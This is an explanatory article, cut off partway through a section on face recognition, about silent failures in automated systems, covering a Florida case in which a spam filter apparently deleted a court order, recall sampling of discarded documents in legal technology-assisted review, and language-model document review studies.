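# Backup outputs and review tools for detecting silent algorithmic failures

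## What a silent failure is: the court order a spam filter deleted

A silent failure is a wrong or missing result that neither a computer system nor its interface signals, so the user has no cue to check. A crash is also a failure, but the user can see it. Silent failures occur wherever software sorts, ranks, transcribes or summarizes material that nobody reads in full. For example, an email filter may discard a genuine letter, or a summary may omit the detail its reader needed. More accurate software fails less often, but its remaining failures are no easier to see.

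Designers have therefore tried to give people something to look at besides the result, such as the items the software threw out, a tool for reviewing many outputs at once, or a record of the steps behind an answer. Whether these aids work depends a good deal on who looks at them and when. In a Florida dispute over legal fees, almost all of them were missing, and several computer experts testified about exactly what the system had and had not kept.

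### The missing order

On 18 March 2014 a Florida trial court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay its opponent's legal fees in an eminent domain (compulsory taking of property) case. The clerk emailed the order to both sides' lawyers on 20 March, sending the copies for the authority's law firm, Odom & Barlow, at 7:28 p.m. The firm said it had no copy until the time to appeal had passed. On 12 May it asked the trial court to vacate the order and enter it again, which would have allowed a timely appeal. The judge refused, and three judges of the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017). The fees at stake were as high as $1 million, according to a local newspaper report cited in the ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure*, published when the appeal court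 issued an earlier version of its opinion.

In 2011, about two months after installing a Microsoft Exchange mail server with a built-in spam filter, the firm set the filter to permanently delete suspected spam without notifying the recipient. William Hankins, the firm's computer consultant, advised the partner Richard Barlow against this, warning that the built-in filter was very unreliable and would catch genuine mail. He thought an outside company that filtered spam full time would do better, but Barlow did not want to spend the extra money. James Todd, another expert at the hearing, testified that he did not recommend this setup to any business and that a client who insisted on it would have to sign a waiver.

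The experts could trace only part of the message's path from the mail log on the clerk's server. A sending server looks up the recipient's server, opens a connection and waits for an "okay". It then transmits the message and waits for another "okay" to confirm that the data has arrived. Todd called this exchange a handshake and likened it to putting a letter in a mailbox. Spam filtering happens afterwards, using settings that only the recipient controls. The clerk's log showed no error message or bounce for the fee order. Nobody could establish what happened next, because Odom & Barlow's server was configured to keep no email logs, which saved drive space. Stephen Reyes, who also testified, searched a server and five workstations at the firm and found neither the emails nor any evidence that someone had destroyed them. He said the message had more likely than not arrived, but he would not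 say so for certain. Hankins thought it possible that the server had deleted the order as spam. The server's settings make that deletion probable, but no witness proved it.

The Florida appeal judges did not need that proof to hold that the firm's neglect was not "excusable neglect", a ground on which Florida courts may reopen an order. The trial court could reasonably find that the order had reached the firm's server, and that the firm had made "a conscious decision to use a defective email system without any safeguards or oversight".

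The judges listed an online backup system, which would have cost about $700 to $1,200 a year, among the rejected safeguards. Hankins proposed it in 2015, when the order had been missing for at least most of a year and the firm had already gone to court over it, so the firm did not lose its appeal by rejecting it. Barlow had rejected the advice about the filter before the order went missing. Reyes did fault the firm for running a server with no backup at all, and said that backup data could have yielded information about other correspondence and about changes to the email system. But an ordinary backup copies what a server has stored, so it may not capture a message that a filter drops on arrival.

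The trial court heard the fee motion in January 2013, asked both parties for proposed orders, and then issued nothing for fourteen months. During the wait, Joe Fixel, who led for the opponent, had a paralegal check the court's website every three weeks. He also suggested that the two firms jointly ask for a case management conference, in case the court had overlooked the matter. Barlow refused, so Fixel's side filed a motion for a status conference. Before that conference took place, three attorneys and the paralegal at Fixel's firm received the orders by email. When thirty days passed without payment, the paralegal contacted Odom & Barlow, whose office asked for copies of the orders, which appears to be how the firm learned of them.

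Fixel's firm turned out not to need its website check, but the check would have worked even if email had failed, because it did not depend on the firm's mail server. The judges concluded that with a similar routine, Odom & Barlow would have found the order in time to appeal. Such checks have to be repeated at intervals shorter than the time allowed to act.

### What the firm had not kept

On the evening of 20 March the server accepted a message, and the filter probably classed it as spam and dropped it. A system's *internals* are steps like these between input and output. They include logs, scores and intermediate results, and in newer AI systems the activity inside the model. Four technical witnesses could only estimate what happened to the message. One log line with the sender, the time and the filter's classification would have settled the question.

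The message itself was gone as well. A *backup output* is anything that a system keeps and makes viewable besides the result it acts on: discarded items, lower-ranked candidates, alternative drafts, the original source. (This is a working term, since the field has no standard one, and it does not refer to backup copies of a disk.) For a spam filter, the usual backup output is a quarantine folder, often labelled "spam" or "junk", which holds suspected messages for someone to review. Those messages make up the filter's *discard pile*. With the setting Odom & Barlow used, the filter kept no discard pile.

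To find the order in the following weeks, someone at the firm would have needed a reason to look and a convenient way to do it. A notice could have given them the reason, since Todd testified that a filter can alert recipients to mail it has identified as spam. A *review tool*, an interface for sorting, filtering, comparing and judging many outputs, could have made looking convenient. For email, this might be just a quarantine list that a secretary can sort by sender to spot anything from the court's address. The secretary would then be the *reviewer*, the person who checks the outputs, whatever their job title. But the quarantine was empty, so no review tool could have shown the order.

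One backup output survived outside the firm's system. The court's electronic docket was the original source, and lawyers on both sides could consult it at any time, but no one at Odom & Barlow had the job of checking it.

Quarantine folders, notices and logs help in different ways. A folder keeps the message but doesn't alert anyone to it. The Florida District Court of Appeal cited cases of lawyers who got into trouble this way. In *Onwuchekwe v. Okeke* (2010), a federal appeals court let stand a finding that sending court communications to the spam folder was inexcusable neglect. In *PNC Bank v. Lucmaur* (2015), an email service had flagged the court's notice as spam, and the judge observed that checking the docket would have revealed a motion that might decide the whole case. A notice does alert the recipient, but one for every suspected message would put the nuisance back in the inbox,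 and a weekly digest can arrive after a short deadline has passed. A log takes little space and helps an investigator afterwards, but it can't restore the text of a message, and people read mail logs only when they already suspect something.

Folders can also disappear from view without anyone deleting them. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, a working draft on interface design, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) describe how two of them forwarded mail from one account to another. The forwarding account held back whatever it had labelled as spam, so the combined inbox had no combined spam folder. They say they were embarrassed by messages they later found in the forwarding account's spam folder, and learned painfully to check it.

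### The errors that reach the inbox and the errors that do not

A filter can make two kinds of error. It can flag an item it should have passed (a *false positive*), such as a genuine message treated as spam, or pass an item it should have flagged (a *false negative*), such as spam that it lets through. The table shows the four possible outcomes for a filter on Odom & Barlow's setting.

| | Filter delivers the message | Filter deletes the message |
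|---|---|---|
| **Genuine message** | Correct. The recipient reads it. | False positive. The recipient sees nothing. |
| **Spam** | False negative. The recipient sees spam in the inbox. | Correct. The recipient sees nothing. |

Both cells in the right-hand column look the same to the recipient, so nobody can tell from the inbox alone whether a filter deletes only spam or also the occasional court order. Glassman and colleagues use spam detection as their example of an invisible choice for this reason. The recipient can see spam in the inbox and remove it with a click, but does not learn that a wrongly flagged message exists.

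Suppose that 1,000 messages arrive in a month, 700 genuine and 300 spam, and that the filter deletes 290 of the spam messages and 5 genuine ones. The inbox then holds 695 genuine messages and 10 spam messages, so the recipient sees only 10 of the filter's 15 mistakes. The recipient complains about the spam and the administrator tightens the filter, which then deletes 299 spam messages and 20 genuine ones. Visible mistakes fall from 10 to 1, but invisible mistakes rise from 5 to 20, which raises the total from 15 to 21. The filter has become worse at keeping genuine messages, which is what a law firm cares about, but it seems better to everyone in the office.

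*Recall*, the share of all relevant items that a process finds, would show the change. For genuine mail in this example, it drops from 695 in 700 (99.3%) to 680 in 700 (97.1%). But calculating it requires the full count of genuine messages, including those in the discard pile, so somebody has to search the pile or at least sample it, as lawyers do when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. Missing a relevant document does the same harm as losing a genuine message, but it is called a false negative rather than a false positive because document-review software flags what is relevant, while a spam filter flags what is unwanted.

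Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of advice for people who build AI products, classes errors partly by who perceives them. If a friend's flight confirmation puts an unwanted event in a user's calendar, the user perceives an error even though the software worked as intended. A silent failure is what the chapter calls a "background error", in which the system is not working correctly but neither it nor the user detects the problem. The chapter's example is a search engine that returns an incorrect result to a user who cannot tell that it is wrong. User feedback is unlikely to reveal such errors, so a company that estimates its error rate from complaints will underestimate it. Glassman and colleagues add that when a system learns from its users, nobody can flag an unnoticed error for use in later training.

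The two sources disagree about how to handle background errors. Google PAIR tells designers that they need not explain these errors in the interface, because users do not see them, and recommends a dedicated quality assurance process that stress-tests the system. Glassman and colleagues hold that the interface is often the reason users do not see them. In the Florida case, their view is more useful to the person affected. Even if the filter's maker had found through testing that it deletes, say, one genuine message in two hundred, Odom & Barlow would not have learned that the deleted message was a fee order with a deadline. Someone who knew about the case had to see the message. Testing is still useful, because it is hard for users to decide how often to open the quarantine folder without some idea of the filter's error rate.

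### Noticing, judging, recovering

Much advice on AI interfaces concerns recovery, such as letting the user dismiss, edit or undo a suggestion. Glassman and colleagues point out that two steps come first. The user has to notice that the software has made a choice, then judge that choice with enough context to form an opinion independently of the software. In the Florida case, recovery would have been easy, because a lawyer who had the order only needed to file a notice of appeal. But a "not spam" button would not have helped a lawyer who did not know there was a message to recover.

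A search by one of the paper's authors shows how people can misjudge a result even when they can see it. She asked Google how the chance of fraternal twins changes with a mother's age. An AI-generated answer at the top of the page gave rates of between 5.1% and 6.9% for women in several age brackets over 35, and an automatic extract further down gave the same figures. The rates struck her as surprisingly high, but the trend was the one she expected. On the source page, she found that the figures covered only women using assisted reproduction, where the transfer of more than one embryo is not uncommon. The page also gave a rate for women under 35, higher than all the others, which both answers had left out. Every number on the results page was copied accurately, but a reader without the omitted context would still have been misinformed. The agreement between the two answers would have made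 this worse, because they looked like separate confirmations but came from the same page.

A search about folic acid in pregnancy went better. Google showed two extracts whose recommended daily doses differed by a factor of ten. The difference was too large to ignore, so she opened both sources and learned that one dose applied only to pregnancies at higher risk of a particular birth defect. The second extract alerted her because it disagreed with the first. Backup outputs that share a source or method with the main result can repeat its mistake and give false reassurance.

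People can miss information that is on the screen. Glassman and colleagues mention the well-known experiment in which people busy watching students pass a ball fail to see a man in a gorilla suit walk among them, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. People also miss choices that do not look like choices, such as when a search page presents one answer as if it were fact, or a program makes the same selection every time, so the user never sees an alternative. And sometimes people know there is something to read and decline to read it, as with updated terms and conditions.

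The authors accept that a second AI system that monitors the first and raises an alarm may catch more errors. They object that the second system also makes choices the user would have to notice and judge, and that it can be confidently wrong. Confidence scores have the same problem, they say, because they offer no protection when the system is sure of a mistake. This seems right, though a fallible alarm can still be useful if its errors differ from those of the system it monitors. The paper argues from examples, several of them the authors' own experiences, and does not measure how often people miss things. The only interface the authors regard as fully meeting their standard keeps the whole document legible instead of producing a summary. They concede that such designs may demand more attention from the user and feel slower, and they expect people to accept this mainly when the stakes are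 high.

### Automation bias and the four outcomes of a review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as excessive and unjustified trust in an automated system's suggestions. Psychologists documented it in aviation and other settings long before current AI. It is difficult to combat because its technical, psychological, social and normative causes interact.

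Automation bias and silent failure are separate problems. A silent failure is a fault of the system and its interface, and even a careful user would miss it if the interface offered nothing to check. Automation bias is a tendency in the user, who may accept a visible error. In practice each makes the other worse. Odom & Barlow's lawyers knew that a ruling was due, but when no order came for fourteen months, they seem to have kept taking the quiet inbox as a sign that the judge had not ruled. The Florida District Court of Appeal quoted another decision, *Pinks v. M & T Bank* (2014), which described lawyers' duty as "something more than blind reliance" on email. It is unclear from the testimony whether Barlow was biased or merely reluctant to spend money and time. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that proving automation bias in a particular decision usually requires knowing what the right decision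 was, and many of the decisions that people oversee have no agreed answer.

Counting what reviewers do is better than guessing at their state of mind. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes counting four outcomes when people check what software has read from invoices and bank statements. The software might, for example, misread 1,250.00 as 12,500.00.

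- The reviewer compares the figure with the scanned page and corrects it. The review has caught the error.
- The reviewer approves 12,500.00. The review has accepted the error.
- On another line the software has correctly read a payment in parentheses as a negative amount, and the reviewer, taking the minus sign for a mistake, removes it. A correct output is now wrong.
- The scan is too poor for anyone to be sure, and the reviewer passes the case to someone else to decide. This is an escalation.

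Lonkar wants to stop organisations from treating the mere presence of a human checkpoint as evidence of safety. The paper is theoretical and reports no results from real reviewers, but its scheme is useful for assessing studies that do. A warning that makes people more suspicious may increase both the number of errors they catch and the number of correct outputs they spoil, so a study that reports only the errors caught makes the design look better than it is. Escalations also take up somebody's time, and a reviewer who escalates every output hasn't identified any errors.

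Accepted errors are hard to count because, in an ordinary day's log, approving a wrong figure leaves the same entry as approving a right one. An evaluator can tell them apart only with an independent source of correct answers, for example by planting known errors or having someone else check the originals. Lonkar would also give each reviewer a compact packet of evidence with the predicted value, the exact text on the page, its location, the system's confidence and the result of any consistency check. This would help reviewers judge the items they receive, but it wouldn't help them catch an invoice that the software never passed on. All four outcomes require a reviewer to have received something, so Odom & Barlow's missing order would not have appeared under any of them.

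### Logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require both logs and human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 12* requires these systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, and *Article 26* requires the organisations that deploy them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. None of these requirements apply yet, because an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed all the high-risk requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter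 Into Force*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that come under the safety laws in Annex I. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the clause on automation bias will achieve much, because it places the duty on the company that provides the system, while the bias arises in the organisation that uses it and has organisational as well as technical causes. Awareness would also have done little for a lawyer whose filter had left nothing to look at, and Article 12 covers the recording of events but imposes no general duty to keep what a system discards. Even for remote biometric identification, the minimum log content set by the article includes the input data behind each match but not the input data from searches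 that found no one.

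## Legal document review: sampling the files the software set aside

In the United States, Ireland and other common-law countries, each side in a lawsuit can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute. Lawyers call this stage *discovery*. The side that holds the documents also searches them. It receives a list of requests, such as one for all emails about how a company priced its products, and must produce every document that matches, except for privileged material like confidential exchanges with its lawyers. Lawyers call a matching document "responsive".

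A large company's files can run to millions of documents. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, calculate that one person reading 300 documents a day, with no days off, would need nine years to read a million. The Irish lawsuit they worked on, over a failed insurer, involved more than 300 million. Keyword searches reduce the number to read, but people overestimate how many of the relevant documents these searches find. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced searchers aimed to find 75% of the relevant documents and stopped when they believed they had, but they had found only 20%.

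### How ranking leaves most documents unread

*Technology-assisted review* uses a statistical model to decide which documents people read. Lawyers first give the software documents they have already judged, which in the Irish case meant at least five relevant and five irrelevant ones for each topic. The model learns from these examples and scores every document in the collection by how likely it is to be relevant. Reviewers then receive the highest-scoring documents and mark each one relevant or irrelevant. The software retrains the model on their decisions, updates the scores, and sends out the next batch.

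As the relevant documents run out, later batches contain fewer of them. The plan in the Irish case was to stop once fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in each of three consecutive batches of 200, and to leave the rest of the queue unread. Lower cost is one reason to work this way, and Grossman and Cormack (2011), who developed one of the ranking tools, found that combining human judgment with ranking could also find relevant documents more reliably than having people read the whole collection.

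But neither side sees a relevant document that stays in the queue. The side that holds it hasn't read it, and the side that asked for it sees only what its opponent produces, so it can't tell whether the search missed an email or nobody ever wrote one. Odom & Barlow's mail server apparently kept nothing that it filtered out, but review software keeps the whole collection, so somebody can still look through the documents it set aside, which lawyers call the "null set". Reading all of them would defeat the purpose of the ranking, so lawyers read a random sample.

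### The Broiler Chicken order

The best-known instructions for this check come from an antitrust case against American chicken producers. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, dated 3 January 2018, also carries the name of Maura Grossman, the court's special master (an outside specialist who manages part of a case). In *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, the consultant Douglas Forrest credits her with writing the order. The check starts when the side producing documents reasonably believes it has found substantially all of those it has to hand over.

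1. The producing side divides the collection into three groups: documents that the review identified as relevant, documents that a person marked irrelevant, and documents that nobody read because of the software's ranking.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from those marked relevant, 500 from those marked irrelevant and 2,000 from the unread ones.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents into one sample and strips out any sign of which group each came from or how anyone had marked it.
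4. A lawyer who knows the case judges every document in the sample. This expert may have worked on the original review, provided that the earlier decisions stay hidden.
5. The producing side draws up a table that lists each document's number, its group and the expert's decision. It gives the table to its opponent and the special master, together with an estimate of recall and a copy of every relevant document in the sample that it had not already produced or set aside to produce, unless the document is privileged.
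6. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can then go to the judge.

At 300 documents a day, the expert needs about ten working days to do the reading. When people have read the entire collection without ranking it, there is no unread group to sample, and the sample of documents marked irrelevant grows from 500 to 2,500. Gilbert's order thus also provides a check for relevant documents that human reviewers missed.

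The formula in the order's appendix estimates how many relevant documents each group holds, by multiplying the size of the group by the share of its sample that the expert judged relevant. Then:

recall ≈ relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + relevant documents wrongly marked irrelevant + relevant documents never read)

Take an invented collection of 5,000,000 documents.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant in the group |
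|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 50 | 75,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 540 | 380,000 |

Recall is 225,000 ÷ 380,000, or about 59%. The review missed an estimated 155,000 relevant documents, and reviewers had opened almost half of them.

Many legal teams sample only the unread pile. In this example, they would assume that all 250,000 documents marked relevant were correct, add the estimated 80,000 relevant documents in the unread pile, and report a recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Removing the 25,000 documents that reviewers wrongly marked relevant lowers recall to 74%. Also counting the 75,000 that they wrongly marked irrelevant lowers it to 59%, so most of the 17-point difference comes from relevant documents the reviewers missed.

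Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review tool, warns that its check does not look for human error. For users who are unsure which option to pick, Relativity recommends a fuller one that samples the whole project and estimates recall. Even then, the software treats documents with an earlier decision as correctly marked and does not send them for another review. A sample drawn from every group therefore isn't enough unless someone judges every document in it afresh.

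### What a sample of 2,000 can establish

A different random sample of the same unread pile would probably contain slightly more or fewer than 40 relevant documents. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. For 40 relevant documents in a sample of 2,000, the range is roughly 1.4% to 2.7%, or 56,000 to 108,000 documents in a pile of four million. For the 50 relevant documents in the sample of 500 marked irrelevant, the range is about 7.5% to 13%, or 56,000 to 98,000 documents. With the sampling error of all three groups combined, recall in the example lies between about 54% and 64%, a wide range but still well below 76%.

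A sample of 2,000 documents can contain no relevant ones even when the unread pile does. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.15%. Finding none in a sample from four million documents is therefore still compatible with about 6,000 relevant ones in the pile. Whether 6,000 is a lot depends on how many the reviewers found. Ignoring the reviewers' own mistakes, recall would be 97% if they had found 225,000 relevant documents and 50% if they had found 6,000.

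Lawyers often report the result of such a sample as *elusion*, the share of the discard pile that is relevant, which is 2% in the invented example. Elusion is easy to estimate, but readers can easily mistake a low figure for evidence of a thorough search. Its denominator is the discard pile, which consists mostly of irrelevant documents, while the denominator of recall is all the relevant documents. When relevant documents are rare, they make up only a small share of a large discard pile, even after a bad search.

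Lilith Bat-Leah compares two cases in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. In both, 100,000 documents remain unread and a sample of 383 contains five relevant ones. The elusion rate, the share of unread documents that are relevant, is therefore between 0.4% and 3% in both cases, or 400 to 3,000 documents. Recall is between 91% and 99% if the reviewers have already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if they have found 4,000.

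She suggests working backwards from the recall that a side wants to show. Suppose reviewers have found 4,000 relevant documents and the target is 75%. They can have missed at most 1,333, or 1.33% of the 100,000 unread documents. If a sample of 1,078 unread documents contains no more than seven relevant ones, elusion is below that limit with 95% confidence. A legal team can use her calculation to decide how many unread documents to sample, but it assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. It therefore leaves out relevant documents that they wrongly marked irrelevant, which Gilbert's order is meant to catch.

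A team could also sample the whole collection at random and count how many of the relevant documents in the sample the review had found. Estimating recall to within five percentage points this way requires about 385 relevant documents in the sample (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², in the least favourable case). That means sampling about 3,850 documents if one in ten is relevant, and 385,000 if one in a thousand is. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, consider such samples prohibitively expensive in many settings.

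Sampling each group separately, as in the chicken case, makes better use of the expert's time because it guarantees 500 documents from each of the two groups that people have read. But Gilbert's order fixes the sample sizes. It lets the producing side object that they are too large, but doesn't provide for enlarging them when relevant documents are rare.

Checking repeatedly during a review causes a subtler error. Some teams have a random sample judged at the start and stop reviewing once they have reached the target share of its relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that on average this stops too early. If the target is 50% and the sample contains ten relevant documents, the review ends when reviewers reach the fifth. Ten random points divide a line into eleven gaps of equal average length, so the fifth point lies on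 average 5/11 of the way along, and average recall is about 45%. With 100 relevant documents in the sample, the shortfall is only half a percentage point. Under one of the rules the paper proposes instead, reviewers need to reach at most one more relevant sample document before stopping.

In the chicken case, the producing side draws its sample after the review has stopped. This avoids the problem of stopping at the first favourable estimate, unless the review fails. If the side then reads a few more documents and samples again until it passes, the same problem returns.

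### Why the expert must not know which pile a document came from

Reviewers who check a discard pile know that it should contain nothing relevant, and that every relevant document they find lowers the recall figure and may prolong the review. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, believe that reviewers therefore apply a much stricter standard of relevance than before, consciously or not. Mixing the discard pile with the other groups of documents keeps reviewers from knowing which group each document came from. A strict expert will then reject borderline documents from every group, which lowers both the number counted as found and the number counted as missed.

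The Irish case allowed a direct comparison. Barristers experienced in such reviews searched 169,000 of the insurer's documents for ten topics, once with Grossman and Cormack's ranking tool and once with a leading commercial one. For six topics, O'Halloran and colleagues then estimated the commercial tool's recall in two ways. In one, an independent reviewer judged a mixed sample blind, much as in the chicken case. In the other, the original barristers judged a sample from the discard pile, which an independent reviewer then rechecked.

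| Topic | Mixed sample, judged blind | Discard sample, original reviewers | Same discard sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical reserves | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3. Claims handling | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4. Underwriting and pricing | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5. Audit work | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7. Dealings with a related company | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9. Financing and guarantees | 55% | 91% | 40% |

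The original reviewers' discard samples gave higher estimates than the blind mixed samples on five topics and a lower one on topic 4. Using an independent reviewer did not reliably help. On topic 7, it raised the estimate further, from 67% to 93%. On topic 9, two readings of the same documents produced estimates of 91% and 40%. When relevant documents are rare, a few changed decisions in the sample can change the estimated number of relevant documents in the discard pile by thousands.

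These numbers call for some caution. Harbison and colleagues report somewhat different results for the same tests, including 88% instead of 69% for the blind sample on topic 3, which would leave almost no gap between the methods there. Grossman and Cormack, whose tool did better in the comparison, also co-wrote both papers. The pattern on topics 7 and 9 is large enough to hold despite these doubts, but the exact size of the overestimate isn't settled.

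Topic 6, on the insurance market and the company's business model, had the most extreme result. The team ran no blind mixed sample for it, but estimated recall at 98% and 100% from the two readings of the discard sample. Harbison and colleagues attributed this to the topic's wording, which was so ambiguous that reviewers could justify marking practically every document in the sample irrelevant.

An expert reviewing blind still has to decide what counts as relevant, and experienced lawyers can disagree substantially about that. In the Irish case, pairs of barristers who had been briefed together from the same material agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they both reviewed. The solicitors who checked their work disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. On one topic, a barrister was still marking 86% of his documents relevant after his three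 colleagues had stopped finding relevant ones and ended their review.

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that estimates of recall are valid only if the judgments behind them are independent of the review. In litigation, however, the same decisions often train the software, determine when it stops and measure how well it did. They also conclude that even a valid estimate, such as a recall of 75%, is useful only for comparing one method with another. They therefore add blind judgments to the review while it is running, so that lawyers can compare its recall with what careful people would have achieved by reading the whole collection.

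### What was missed, as well as how much

Gilbert's order describes an estimate of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review when an expert has judged the sample blind. Under the order, however, a lower estimate does not prove a review inadequate, and one in or above this range does not prove it adequate. The parties must also consider the "novelty and materiality" of the missed documents. The producing side must continue its review if the samples suggest that the documents set aside still include a substantial number of relevant ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates.

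This is why the opponent receives the documents themselves. In the invented example, the sample contains 90 missed documents, 50 that reviewers had wrongly marked irrelevant and 40 that nobody had read. A recall of 59% may do no harm if most of these are further copies of a price list the opponent already has. But if six of them concern a meeting that appears nowhere else in the files, the search has probably missed a whole subject, and even a recall of 80% would not be very reassuring. The opponent's lawyers are well placed to notice this because they know what they hoped to find.

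A random sample is unlikely to include any particular document, though. A single decisive email among four million unread documents has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sampled. Picking documents that the software is likely to have misjudged might improve the odds, but a sample chosen that way could not be used in the recall formula without correction. The check in the chicken case shows roughly how much a search has missed and what sort of material it is. To recover the missed documents, the parties have to search again.

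It also covers only part of the search. The order applies the formula to the documents left after keywords and other filters, and assumes that this remainder is complete enough. Forrest points out that the losses multiply. If the keywords let through half of the relevant documents and the ranked review finds 70% of those, the whole search has found only 35%, even though its last stage scored 70%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects to vendors and commentators who want to test only the ranking software and exempt keyword searches and manual review, "as they have always been".

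Gilbert's order has the two sides negotiate the keywords. The producing side proposes search terms, its opponent proposes changes, and the producing side has to support any objections with information such as an estimate of how many extra documents a disputed term would bring in. The opponent can also ask that the email of a few named people go into the ranking without any keyword filter. The order doesn't require anyone to sample the documents excluded by the keywords.

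### Courts and language models in 2025 and 2026

American judges have begun to require the fuller check. In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation in New Jersey, a defendant wanted to test its ranked review by sampling only the documents the software had set aside. On 11 April 2025 Magistrate Judge Singh rejected the plan, which she feared would produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations", and ordered the defendant to follow the Broiler Chicken procedure. She said she was reluctant to impose an opponent's methods on the party doing the search, but that party still had to show its own methods were reasonable, and on a limited record the defendant had not done so. A California federal court imposed a similar requirement in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, ordering samples of the same size from the same three groups. Forrest, who reports both rulings, has advised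 the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

Those rulings concern software that learns from reviewers' decisions. With a large language model, a lawyer instead describes in writing what counts as relevant, and the model labels the documents, giving reasons and citations. Even if the model labels the entire collection, the documents it labels irrelevant are still a discard pile, because no person has looked at them. The sampling method carries over easily because it only requires someone to draw documents from each group and judge them blind.

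The law is less settled. In January 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn reported in *Guardrails Before Greenlights* that it had found no legal authority declaring it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents are relevant. In England and Wales, the Law Gazette reports that a lack of guidance has held back adoption and that a working group on the disclosure rules is considering a best-practice guide.

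Researchers have used both kinds of check on the same documents. In June 2026 Robert Keeling and three co-authors published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper from the law firm Redgrave. They took 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt and set a difficult test of relevance, which required a document to show compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A team of 24 people reviewed the collection with ranking software, and a language-model tool from Relativity reviewed it separately. An expert then judged 1,000 randomly chosen documents blind and found 73 relevant.

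*Gen AI TAR*, Neil Cameron's critical reading of the paper, reports that the language model found 88% of the documents the expert judged relevant (its recall), and the human team found 64%. The model also flagged more irrelevant documents than the team did. One lawyer spent 18 hours on the language-model review, while the team spent 1,123 hours on its own. The sample had only 73 relevant documents, so each recall figure could be off by around ten points, though Cameron accepts that the difference between them is more than noise.

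In its own quality check, the team had sampled the discard pile, found nothing relevant and reported a recall of 100%. That figure and the 64% can both be right, because a relevant document that a reviewer wrongly marks irrelevant never enters the discard pile, so a sample of the pile can't contain it. The mistake also becomes training data, and the software may then rank similar documents lower. Keeling and his co-authors stress that the 64% measures this particular combination of reviewers, quality control and software, not ranking in general. Their result is useful partly because it comes from outside Grossman and Cormack's circle and shows the same fault in the discard-pile check.

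The expert was fallible too. After the blind round, the researchers showed him the model's reasoning for documents he had marked irrelevant. Of 151 close calls, he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If he was right to change his mind, his blind judgments had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Nobody tested whether the model's arguments could also have changed his mind about documents he had marked relevant.

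Cameron suspects automation bias, because the study provides no way to tell a correction from a persuasive mistake. In an earlier test, described in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues found that the same tool had a recall of 89% when measured against human reviewers' coding of 1,600 documents. That figure measures agreement with the reviewers, including any mistakes the model shares with them. Cameron proposes showing an expert the model's reasoning on documents marked relevant as well as irrelevant, and having an independent expert judge which changes of mind were right.

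## Face recognition: lists of possible matches and the people who check them

People who check face recognition results mostly look at what the software has picked out, whereas a lawyer who samples a discard pile looks for documents that the software wrongly set aside. The face recognition software produces a *candidate list*, a ranked list of photos that might show the person in question, and the reviewers decide whether any photo does. If they choose wrongly, the failure is silent for everyone who receives only the chosen name, because a false match looks the same on paper as a true one.

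### How a search fills its list

A search starts from a *probe*, such as a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features, and compares it with the template of every photo in a database. It gives each photo a similarity score and ranks the photos by score. The operator can also set a threshold, the minimum score for a photo to count as a match. A higher threshold lets through fewer photos of the wrong person (false positives) but rejects more photos of the right one (false negatives).

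Checking a traveller against their own passport takes one comparison, while searching a database takes one for every photo in it. Suppose that one comparison in a million between different people scores above the threshold. A search of ten million photos then produces about ten false matches:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

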